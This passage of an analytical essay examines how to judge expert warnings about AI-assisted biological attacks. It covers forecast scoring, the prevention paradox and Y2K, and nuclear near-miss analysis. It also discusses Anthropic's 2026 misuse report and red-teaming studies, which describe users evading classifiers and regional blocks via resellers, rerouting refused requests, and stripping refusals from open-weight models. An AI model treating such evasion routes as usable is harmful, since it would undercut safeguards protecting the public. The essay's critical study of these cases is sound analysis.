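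There are good reasons not to trust the survey that far. Lugar said it was not a scientific poll. He surveyed people whose opinions he valued, partly to draw attention to the spread of weapons. Booker and colleagues add that the survey did not record the experts' reasoning or the range of uncertainty around each answer. Answers also cluster suspiciously between 50% and 59%. On the five-year biological question, 8% of respondents chose that band, compared with 4% for the band below and 1% for the band above. Many of them probably wrote 50%, a figure people often choose when they have no idea, so the averages probably include answers that were not real forecasts.

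Few later writers passed these cautions on. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey, 105 of which use it without explicitly criticising its methods or results. One exception was the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in The Wall Street Journal in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk, because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable.

### The 2015 Delphi study

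Ten years after Lugar's survey, Boddie, Watson and colleagues used a more careful method in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (*Science*, 2015). They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and may then revise their own. The 59 participants were US experts in fields ranging from veterinary medicine to counterterrorism. In slides from a talk in Geneva, *Assessing the Biological Threat* (2015), Boddie explained that expert judgement was necessary because there are few historical examples and little intelligence.

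The question was also better defined. According to an Ars Technica article reposted as *Risk* (2015), it concerned a large-scale biological weapons attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years. The answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%. The threshold is fairly low, since "affecting" includes people who fall ill and recover. The 1984 salad-bar attack would have qualified because it made about 750 people ill, although it killed nobody.

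The ten years have passed, and no such attack is publicly known. The table scores the ten-year forecasts from both exercises. Its last column compares each with a rival forecast of 0.3% a year, which is about 3% over ten years and has a Brier score of 0.0009.

| Ten-year forecast | Probability | Brier score | Ratio in the rival's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, median | 20% | 0.04 | 1.2 |
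| Lugar survey, mean | 32.6% | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Delphi study, mean | 57.5% | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Four highest answers in the Lugar survey | at least 97% | at least 0.94 | at least 32 |

The Delphi group did worse than a forecaster who answered 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Even so, a minister who initially considered the group's mean and the rival equally likely to be right would still give the group a 30% chance. The outcome rules out only individual forecasts of 100%, because they gave it a probability of zero.

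When a single event fails to happen, the score only ranks people by how low their estimates were. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the rest, and younger people gave lower ones than baby boomers, so both groups scored better. This doesn't show that they were better forecasters, because a biologist who said 1% after careful thought gets the same score as a colleague who said 1% out of habit.

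Other predictions have been bolder than Graham-Talent's, which put the chance at slightly better than even. Leitenberg quotes Senator William Frist, who in 2005 called a biological terrorist attack "inevitable" within ten years. If "inevitable" means 100%, his Brier score is 1, the worst possible, unless the ricin letters of 2013 count as the attack. Frist set no threshold, but he was describing the greatest existential threat in the world, so he probably meant something worse than a few letters that killed nobody. In 1961 the Saturday Review published John Wharton's prediction that, "barring a miracle", nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980.

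### Why the Brier score barely separates small probabilities

Most current forecasts about AI and biology are far below 57.5%, and there the Brier score has trouble. Suppose the true risk is 0.3% a year. A forecaster who says 0.1% understates it threefold, and one who says 1% overstates it more than threefold. Their expected scores exceed the best possible score by the square of the gap between forecast and truth, as follows from the formula given earlier for a forecaster whose real belief is *q*:

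- for the forecast of 0.1%, (0.001 − 0.003)² = 0.000004
- for the forecast of 1%, (0.01 − 0.003)² = 0.000049

The best possible score is about 0.003, because even a perfect forecaster is penalized for not knowing which year will bring an attack. Error adds about 0.1% to that penalty for the first forecaster and about 1.6% for the second. Luck can easily hide differences this small. The gap between the two forecasters would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 1,900 independent questions of the same kind. Yet a minister who buys vaccine in proportion to expected deaths would buy ten times as much on the second forecast as on the first.

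The Brier score also penalizes the two errors unequally, because it squares the gap in percentage points. If the true risk is 0.3%, forecasts of 0.9% and 0.1% are both off by a factor of three, but the expected penalty for the error is nine times as large for the 0.9% forecast.

The log score is more sensitive. Its expected penalties for the forecasts of 0.1% and 1% are about 0.0013 and 0.0034, or 6% and 17% of the best possible score. But it doesn't distinguish two forecasters any sooner, because the difference between their total log scores over a run of years is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% therefore take the same 90 years to reach a ratio of 3.

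### Judging only the disasters

If an attack happens, journalists will look for and find people who predicted it. In a 2017 paper in Statistical Science, Sebastian Lerch and colleagues described a problem with assessing forecasts only in cases where something extreme occurred, which they called the forecaster's dilemma. A scoring rule that normally rewards honesty stops doing so, and the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

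Imagine 100 situations, each with a 5% chance of disaster, and exactly five disasters. A careful forecaster says 5% each time, an alarmist says 90% and a dismissive forecaster says 0%. (The numbers are invented.) These are their average Brier scores:

| Forecaster | The 5 disasters only | The 95 quiet cases only | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (5%) | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
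| Dismissive (0%) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |

The alarmist looks brilliant if we score only the disasters, and the dismissive forecaster looks perfect if we score only the quiet cases. AI biosecurity warnings can so far be scored only on quiet cases, because no attack has occurred. The careful forecaster has the best score in the last column, but only narrowly.

Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case with rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. When the forecast is of a quantity, such as deaths in an epidemic, these rules can focus on how much probability the forecaster gave to very large numbers, even in quiet years. This removes the incentive to exaggerate the risk of disaster, but there are still few disasters to learn from.

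Lists of failed warnings, such as Mueller's and Leitenberg's, can mislead sceptics in the same way. The Lugar survey and the Delphi study are better evidence because each recorded all its respondents' answers before anyone knew the outcome, though critics can still choose which surveys to cite.

### The size of the harm

A probability doesn't measure how bad the event would be. The Delphi study's 57.5% was for an attack affecting at least 100 people, Lugar's 32.6% was for "numerous fatalities", and the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% is for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. Because the experts were answering different questions, the three numbers don't show that experts have become much calmer since 2015.

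A less likely attack can easily be the greater risk if it would kill many more people. Multiplying the 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's model by the yearly chance of about 1% with AI coaching gives an expected 25,000 deaths a year. An attack like the anthrax letters, which killed five people, would cause an expected one death a year even if its yearly probability were 20%. Twenty-five years without an attack are reasonable evidence that the yearly risk of such letters is not as high as 20%, but they barely change the estimate for the epidemic, which accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

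Leitenberg opens by comparing the five Americans killed by bioterrorism with the roughly 1.5 million who die each year from cancer, tobacco, obesity and hospital infections. The comparison describes the past accurately, but using it to guide future spending assumes that the worst attack has already happened. Those who worry about a much larger attack, however, have little evidence for estimating its toll. A critic in MIT Technology Review compared seven published estimates of the deaths from a hypothetical anthrax attack, the lowest of which started at zero, and concluded that the data were too limited for accurate projections.

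### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some sceptics think that experts should stop producing such numbers for governments. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, by working from a well-tested theory, or by relying on personal judgement. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable class of past events and no theory, so only judgement remains, and nobody can check judgement about events this rare. In their view, a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge such events, because scoring hardly penalises forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. They also argue that a government should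 not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable citizens can reject.

Their argument is about extinction, but much of it also applies to biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with computer security, where experts can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws. No similar records exist for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never occurred. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) make the related complaint that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons.

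A biological attack is a chain of steps, and researchers can study some of them separately. Righetti does this using case studies and comparable events, so the model doesn't rely on a direct guess at the final probability, which is an advantage over a single unexplained number. But the final estimate is only as reliable as its least reliable factor, which is probably the number of capable people who would ever try. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it one of the field's "myths" that terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties, and says hardly anyone has analysed the potential attackers.

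Another reply is to improve how experts give their opinions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends panels that include weapons specialists and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity experts, training in calibration, and a structured way of handling disagreement. These proposals are sensible, but the 2015 study is discouraging. It used a mixed panel, anonymity, feedback and a second round, and the final estimates still ranged from 1% to 100%.

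We can check some of these probabilities against the years without an attack. Booker and colleagues did this, and the highest probabilities matched the record poorly. The check fails for risks of around 1% a year or less, where most forecasts about AI and biology now lie. For those, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we cannot tell from the record whose forecast is correct.

It doesn't follow that a government can do without probabilities. A minister who rejects every estimate and buys no vaccine has behaved as though the risk were low. Often the minister needs to know only whether the risk is above some level. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of the epidemic in Righetti's model, and that the same money spent elsewhere would save 1,000 lives a year. With 2.5 million deaths at stake, the precaution is the better purchase if the yearly risk exceeds 0.08%. The two groups who reviewed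 the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They disagree sixfold, but both would buy it. (A sceptic can fairly object that nobody has validated the halving or the 2.5 million either.)

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend favoring policies that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Disease surveillance passes this test because it also catches natural outbreaks. Barring most biologists from the best AI models does not, because it would slow ordinary medical research every year, and whether that is justified depends on whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or 1%.

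## Warnings that may have prevented the attack

The calculation based on years without an attack did not account for what people were doing about the risk. AI developers have been adding safeguards, partly because experts warned them, and a year without an attack could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the threat never existed. A warning that leads to successful prevention therefore looks like a false alarm, a problem known as the prevention paradox.

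### Related ideas

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the original prevention paradox in 1981. A measure that "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual", as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes him. A seat-belt law saves many lives, but most drivers never have a crash in which the belt would matter. Rose's paradox is about how a benefit is spread over people, and it doesn't depend on anyone doubting that the benefit exists. Chapman (2001), in *The paradox of prevention*, used the phrase in a sense closer to the one that matters for warnings, pointing out that people don't wake up and thank a road safety committee because they didn't die the day before.

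The preparedness paradox is the mistake of thinking a danger was small because preparation limited the damage. Anyone who uses the term assumes that the preparation worked, which is disputed in the case of AI and biological attacks.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that makes itself false because people react to it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in his 1948 essay on the opposite, the self-fulfilling prophecy. A warner who claims that their warning prevented an attack has to show that it changed what people did and that the change helped prevent the attack.

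Machine-learning researchers study such effects under the name "performative prediction", which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction "performatively stable" if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it.

When a government acts on a forecast, there may be no single number that stays correct after publication. Imagine a country where the yearly risk of an attack is 5%, and where the government will take precautions that cut the risk to 1%, but only if the official forecast is at least 3%. Any forecast of 3% or more lowers the risk to 1%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 5%, so every single number is wrong once published. The forecaster can instead publish two numbers, 5% without the precautions and 1%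 with them, and be scored on the one that matches what the government did.

### Two arguments from a quiet year

Warners and sceptics can both turn a year without an attack into an argument. The warner's goes like this:

1. Experts warned of an attack.
2. Developers and governments took precautions.
3. No attack followed.
4. Therefore the precautions prevented an attack.

The sceptic's is shorter:

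1. Experts warned of an attack.
2. No attack followed.
3. Therefore there was no serious threat.

When precautions were taken and no attack occurred, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was right. A warner who credits the precautions assumes that an attack would have happened without them, and a sceptic who dismisses the warning assumes that a serious threat would have led to an attack by now despite them. Both assumptions are about things nobody observed.

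The quiet year provides little evidence. The earlier example of the health minister's two advisers illustrates this if their figures of 5% and 0.5% are the yearly risks without safeguards and both accept that safeguards remove 80% of that risk.

| | Alarmed adviser | Calm adviser | Likelihood ratio of a quiet year (alarmed to calm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without safeguards | 5% | 0.5% | 0.955 |
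| Yearly risk with safeguards | 1% | 0.1% | 0.991 |

If safeguards are in place and a year passes without an attack, a minister who began the year undecided between the two advisers would end it 49.8% confident in the alarmed one. At that rate, it would take about 121 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the calm adviser by 3 to 1, compared with about 24 years if there were no safeguards.

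The warner's argument fails even if the alarmed adviser is right. In 100 such years, there would be five attacks without safeguards. The safeguards stop four of them, which leaves 99 quiet years, and 95 of those would have been quiet anyway. Crediting the safeguards for any particular quiet year is therefore wrong about 96% of the time, even though they prevent four attacks over the century.

One expert may believe that the annual risk of an attack would be 5% without safeguards and that safeguards remove 80% of it, while another believes that the risk is 1% and that the safeguards are useless. With the safeguards in place, both forecast a 1% risk each year. No record of attacks, however long, can show which of them is right, because both give every possible record the same probability. They would still advise a minister differently, since only the first has a reason to keep paying for the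 safeguards.

### The year-2000 computer bug

People also argued over whether warnings about the year-2000 computer bug had prevented a disaster, and they had more evidence than one uneventful date. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s consultants and officials warned of failures in systems from payrolls to lifts, and a minority expected civilisation to collapse. American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, and one estimate put worldwide spending at $500 billion. When the date arrived there were delayed Medicare payments, some double billing by credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong futures exchange, but no serious disruption.

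The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which had overseen preparations for the Y2K computer bug, concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary. Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it had been wasted.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries that did little about the Y2K bug. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Governments in Eastern Europe and in poorer countries almost ignored the bug. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries fared about as well as the ones that had spent heavily.

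Guenier (2000), the director of Taskforce 2000, defended the repairs in *Y2K aftermath*. He wrote that big companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the bug, even if their governments had been less active in public. He compared the spending to fire insurance and thought that those who did little had been lucky. The senators added that many countries made late repairs with the help of American tools and experience, turned their computers' clocks back, or switched to manual operation. The most important reply, from an article in The Conversation, is that suppliers sent software patches worldwide, so the people who prepared also protected the people who didn't.

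If that is right, Italy was protected. National spending shows which countries paid for protection, which may not be the countries that had it. But Quiggin has a good reply. The warnings were that somebody needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, which a patch written abroad can't do. And if waiting for other people's patches worked well for Italy, Australia might have done the same.

Small American businesses make a better comparison, because they operated in the same highly computerised country. Surveys before the date had found many of them unprepared, yet few reported trouble afterwards. Quiggin infers that they fixed things as they failed. Some failures may have gone unreported. The senators noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had found incidents in many of them. But the warnings were about failures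 too large to go unreported.

Some evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin points out that nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999. The senators' own report describes tests in late 1999 that implied a failure rate of 0.001% for chips built into equipment, at least 2,000 times lower than the 2% to 3% projected earlier. These tests examined the threat itself, so they could be done before the outcome was known.

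The Y2K bug was real, and in surveys before 2000 more than 70% of companies said they had already had glitches. Even Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems. The evidence from Italy, small firms and 1999 counts against the predicted collapse, and against the claim that only a huge programme could avert it. That evidence doesn't show how much of the $100 billion was well spent. Almost ten years later, Slate found that no government, private or academic body had looked into the question after the senators finished.

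Both men also had earlier positions to defend. Guenier's organisation had told people to stay out of Italy, and Quiggin had called the problem overblown in print before the date. Quiggin's explanation for the overspending applies to officials more generally. Someone who recommended full repairs ran little risk because they could always credit a quiet outcome to the repairs, but someone who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure.

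### Models without safeguards, and timing

A model without safeguards is the AI counterpart of Italy. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A claim of prevention would need evidence that harmful projects got further with unprotected models than with protected ones of similar ability. A claim that the threat never existed would need evidence that capable unprotected models had been available for years and that people who wanted to cause harm had gained nothing from them.

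The main difficulty is the condition "of similar ability". If an unprotected model is as good as the protected ones, attackers can switch to it, and the safeguards prevent little. If it is much worse, a record without attacks shows only that weak models are not dangerous. Suppose half of all attackers would switch to an equally good unprotected model. The safeguards then remove 40% of the risk instead of 80%, the advisers' estimates of the risk with safeguards become 3% and 0.3%, and the likelihood ratio of a year without an attack falls from 0.991 to 0.973. A warner who says that anyone can get round the safeguards therefore can't also give them much credit for the absence of attacks.

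The structural biologist and bioengineer Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, doubts that stronger safeguards on frontier models would prevent biological threats as they would cyberattacks, because chatbots are not the key AI tools for designing biological molecules. If Kaelber is right, chatbot safeguards explain even less of why no attack has occurred.

Year-2000 repairs also protected people who had not paid for them, but AI capabilities can spread without the safeguards. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to these models. If such models become capable enough in biology, they will offer a fairer test than today's unprotected models of whether safeguards prevent attacks, though relying on such a test would be worrying.

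The timing of suspicious activity can also help show whether safeguards are preventing harm. If they are, the activity should rise as models become more capable and fall soon after a safeguard is introduced, without moving to another provider. If there was no threat, it should not rise. However, Anthropic says it launched its recent, more capable models with stronger safeguards already in place. That is sensible policy, but it means there has been little time when a model was both highly capable and lightly protected, so there is little earlier data for comparison.

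The remaining kind of evidence is an attempt that somebody stopped. To count as prevention, a case would have to show that a person intended harm and could probably have achieved it, that the safeguard stopped them, and that they did not just carry on elsewhere. One well-documented case would be stronger evidence than decades without an attack, because it would show directly that there had been something to prevent.

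### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 comes closer to this than anything else a developer has published. Anthropic says it is the first private company to share evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they reached it by hiding their location or going through resellers. The table describes the cases in general terms. A classifier here is a program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones.

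| Case | Research | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funding application to alter a virus, for work at a military research institute | The classifier blocked the requests; the platform that sent them passed refused requests to other models |
| 2 | Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | The classifier confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Funding application on poxviruses | The classifier allowed it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
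| 4 | Collection of venom components, with medical aims | The work went ahead largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the account |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins under a national research programme | The same |

None of these cases meets the requirements for a stopped attempt, since Anthropic does not allege any intention to harm. In the first case, the company banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the same research. Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. So the classifier withheld some help but did not stop the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help in the second case was limited and mostly clerical. Anthropic allowed the poxvirus application because the research aimed to weaken the virus. It banned the accounts in the last two cases for evading its regional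 restrictions, which would have broken its rules whatever the users were researching.

Anthropic's conclusion is narrower than some reactions to it. The company takes the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get round its controls for research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company does not know whether the first project was "meant to be weaponised". In the same article Andrew Weber, who had read the report before its release, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which Anthropic had not done.

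Gregory Koblentz does not think the cases show a secret weapons programme. He told Gounder that all the viruses and other disease agents involved already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also do ordinary medical research, as American ones do to protect their troops. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders can't make those checks because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists.

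Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has to hide their location, whether they are working on a weapon or a vaccine. Among these users, hiding it therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, though Koblentz accepts that it could reflect a wish for secrecy. The researcher in the fifth case gave a better reason for suspicion by asking Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Even if weapons researchers were five times as likely as others to ask for this, an initial 1% probability of weapons work would rise only to about 5%.

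Anthropic fairly points out that most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons organisation, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist's sincere belief in a project's medical purpose therefore neither clears the project nor counts against it. If weapons programmes and civilian laboratories both look civilian, Anthropic would need other evidence to tell them apart.

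Five cases mean little unless we know how many projects Anthropic looked at and how it chose among them. The company says it picked the most notable and novel examples of misuse. It also says a separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harm, but Anthropic did not say how many. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described the 35 as efforts "with potentially concerning activity" and omitted that most were ordinary.

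In a hypothetical review of 35 projects, suppose reviewers flag 15% of the innocent ones and 90% of any that serve a weapons programme. They would flag about five projects if all 35 were innocent, and about six if one were not. A reader told only that five or six projects looked suspicious can't tell these situations apart. The reader also needs to know how often the reviewers flag innocent work, which Anthropic has not published. Nor does anyone know how many projects the reviewers missed.

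Anthropic detected the activity, selected the cases, estimated how much Claude had helped and recommended a remedy, which was to offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. The company has a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and careful. Some of what it disclosed is embarrassing, though, such as the operator who came back within days and the poxvirus application written by one of its strong models. Readers can give those admissions more weight than its statement that the classifiers "robustly" guard what they were designed to guard. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the company for publishing, but noted that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires such models to be evaluated for biological risks.

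### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, since reactor accidents are rare and operators spend a great deal on preventing them. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study events that might have led to something worse. The programme's first major report, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The method, called accident precursor analysis, assigns a number to each near miss.

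The number is a conditional probability. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor's core was, given what went wrong. If a part was broken for a time, they calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage.

A simplified example with invented figures shows the steps. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The core will suffer damage only if both backup generators fail, at 5% each, and the operators can't restore power in time, which has a probability of 10%. Multiplying gives 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator was already broken when the storm came, the result is 0.005, or 1 in 200. Nothing happened to the core in either case, but the second storm was a far nearer miss. (A real analysis follows many such paths and allows for a single cause that disables both generators.)

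*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how the NRC filters events. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine exceeded the threshold for a precursor, and an inspection finding added a tenth. For a broken part, the threshold is an increase of one in a million in the probability of core damage. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana burned for 41 minutes and shut down the reactor, but it did not count as a precursor because its core damage probability of about 6 in a million was below the threshold for that type of event at that plant.

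Counting near misses is not enough either. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If biological near misses are similar, one serious case could matter more than all the others in a sweep, and a count of 35 or five would be a poor measure of danger.

An analyst could do the same calculation for an AI case. For a suspicious project, they might multiply a 5% chance that it serves a weapons programme by a 20% chance that it produces a usable weapon, a 1% chance that the state ever uses it and a 20% chance that the result is an epidemic. That comes to 1 in 50,000. All four figures are invented, and people disagree about the first. Changing it to 0.5% gives 1 in 500,000, and changing it to 90%, which a reader convinced by Weber might choose, gives about 1 in 2,800. Publishing such a calculation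 would at least let Weber and Koblentz argue about one factor instead of the whole story.

The NRC's measure for broken parts suggests a second calculation, how much the AI's help raised the probability of an attack, and this increase is what warnings about AI are about. Anthropic's bird flu case might score high on the first calculation, because the research itself is dangerous, but close to zero on the second, because the help was mostly clerical.

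Nuclear analysts have advantages that nobody has for AI and biology. Plant operators have to report specified events, so the NRC knows the total from which it counts precursors, and it can estimate failure rates from decades of experience with pumps and generators. The regulator, not the operator, decides what counts as a precursor. People, unlike equipment, also look for ways around safety systems, as the reseller in Anthropic's first case did within days, so a barrier that held last year may not hold next year. Engineering experience also can't be used to estimate the probability that a government wants a weapon.

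Developers could still close part of the gap without naming any user. They could publish how many biology projects their reviewers examine each month, how many they clear, and how many continue after a ban. Outside specialists could examine a random sample of cleared and flagged cases without knowing which were which. Their disagreements with the company would give a first estimate of how often it flags innocent work.

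## Warnings that rest on unpublished evidence

Anthropic withheld names from its September 2026 misuse report, but readers could see what the users had asked for and how much help they got. Some people who warn about AI and biology disclose far less. They say that experts ran tests, that the results were worrying and that the details are too sensitive to share. Outsiders can't inspect such evidence, but they can't simply ignore it, because some of it would be dangerous to publish.

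### Why warners hold evidence back

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "information hazards", risks that arise from spreading true information. Gregory Lewis and colleagues applied the idea to biotechnology in 2019. They argued that security rules designed for dangerous materials work badly for dangerous knowledge, and that scientists should publish in whatever way most disadvantages attackers. One of their cases was a botulinum toxin that Californian scientists reported in 2013 as a new type. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin for it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding the sequence was reasonable, but it probably delayed that finding.

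Governments classify evidence too. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic doesn't publish the results. The agency gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so even the developer hasn't seen all the evidence about its own model.

On biological threats, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's tests, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of "information access restrictions". The company can measure what Claude does, but intelligence agencies know more about who might misuse it. A company that warns of an attack is therefore partly guessing about the attackers. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, wants evaluators who have security clearance and access to classified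 intelligence on biological threats.

Companies also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. Anthropic made five redactions in a 2026 report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the other. Outside testers also often work under contracts that limit what they may examine or publish.

These reasons apply more strongly to a study's test questions and the model's answers, which may be hazardous, than to its method and result, which usually aren't. Anthropic's system card reports that 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to write plans for new biological procedures, and that those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. An attacker learns almost nothing from that. A result can be hazardous if it shows which dangerous topic a model knows best, but an average over many topics avoids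 this. Readers must take everything on trust, rather than one point, when a warner withholds the method and result along with the questions.

### Anthropic's 2023 study

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) reported the findings of a six-month project on biology. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of a Claude model, through a private interface without the usual monitoring. They found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but not in others. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It called these effects "likely small today, but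 growing relatively fast", and thought the risks might materialise in two to three years.

Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive", but it also left out numbers that would not help anyone make a weapon. It published no scores from the quantitative tests it had developed, and it did not say how many experts or areas there were or what counted as frequent.

The announcement also doesn't make clear whether anyone had measured the comparison with the internet. Its plans for future research include measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine, which Anthropic calls "a very important experiment". If nobody had yet run that experiment, the comparison was the experts' judgement, which may have been good but deserves less weight than a controlled trial.

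Anthropic briefed governments and other developers on the details, but a private briefing doesn't help the public unless somebody who attended publishes an assessment. More than a year later Air Street Press, the blog of an investment firm, called the study "unpublished to this day" and said that OpenAI and the RAND Corporation had tried and failed to replicate it. But nobody can replicate a study without knowing its design. OpenAI and RAND ran their own studies, and a failure to detect an effect is compatible with the effect Anthropic reported, which it called small. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites papers by several other groups for similar findings, but only "statements" for Anthropic's work.

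Anthropic later disclosed much more about newer models. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the design of the company's trials and charts the results. However, Anthropic seems never to have published the scores from 2023.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how many independent sources support a warning. Rocco Casagrande told a Senate forum in December 2023 that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been red-teaming language models with their developers since February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). Anthropic did not name its experts, so readers can't tell from its announcement whether Gryphon's work was a second source or part of Anthropic's own study.

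### How far an outsider should move

Suppose the health minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives novices substantial help. Suppose also that a trial would give an alarming result 80% of the time if the model does give that help and 20% of the time if it doesn't. An alarming result would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the minister's estimate to 50%.

Now suppose the developer announces only alarming results. If the minister knows there was exactly one trial, the minister can still infer the result, because silence means it was reassuring and should lower the estimate to 6%.

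An announcement can mislead a minister who doesn't know how many trials there were. Suppose the developer ran five independent trials and makes an announcement if at least one is alarming. It will almost certainly make one if the model gives substantial help, but even if the model doesn't, the chance of an announcement is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 and should raise the estimate to 27%. With ten trials, the ratio would be 1.1 and the estimate 22%.

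If the developer announces all five trials in advance and then reports every result, the minister can use the whole set:

| Alarming results out of five | Likelihood ratio | Minister's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,024 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1/64 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 6% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 64 | 94% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99.6% |

If one result out of five is alarming, a minister who hears only the announcement raises her estimate from 20% to 27%, while a minister who sees all five results lowers it to 0.4%, even though both may have read a truthful sentence about the alarming trial.

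The same problem can go unnoticed within a single project. Experts who question a model for 150 hours about many topics will probably find some that it handles well. Anthropic did say that expert-level answers were infrequent in most areas and that the effects were small, which someone trying only to alarm people would have left out. But because it didn't say how many areas were tested, its announcement justifies only a small move, closer to the 27% than to the 50%.

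Anthropic doesn't strictly follow the rule in the example either. In 2024 it ran a laboratory trial with eight participants and found no evidence that Claude helped. It reported the result in September 2025, in the same article that announced a larger laboratory study. That study appears to be the one the nonprofit Active Site published in February 2026. Transformer reported that language models gave the 153 novices in it no significant help. Because Anthropic had announced the study beforehand, people would have noticed if the result had never appeared.

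Developers may also select evidence in the opposite direction, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to publish reassuring tests and hold back alarming ones. An outsider has to work out what the developer stood to gain at the time before adjusting for selection.

### Whether silence is evidence

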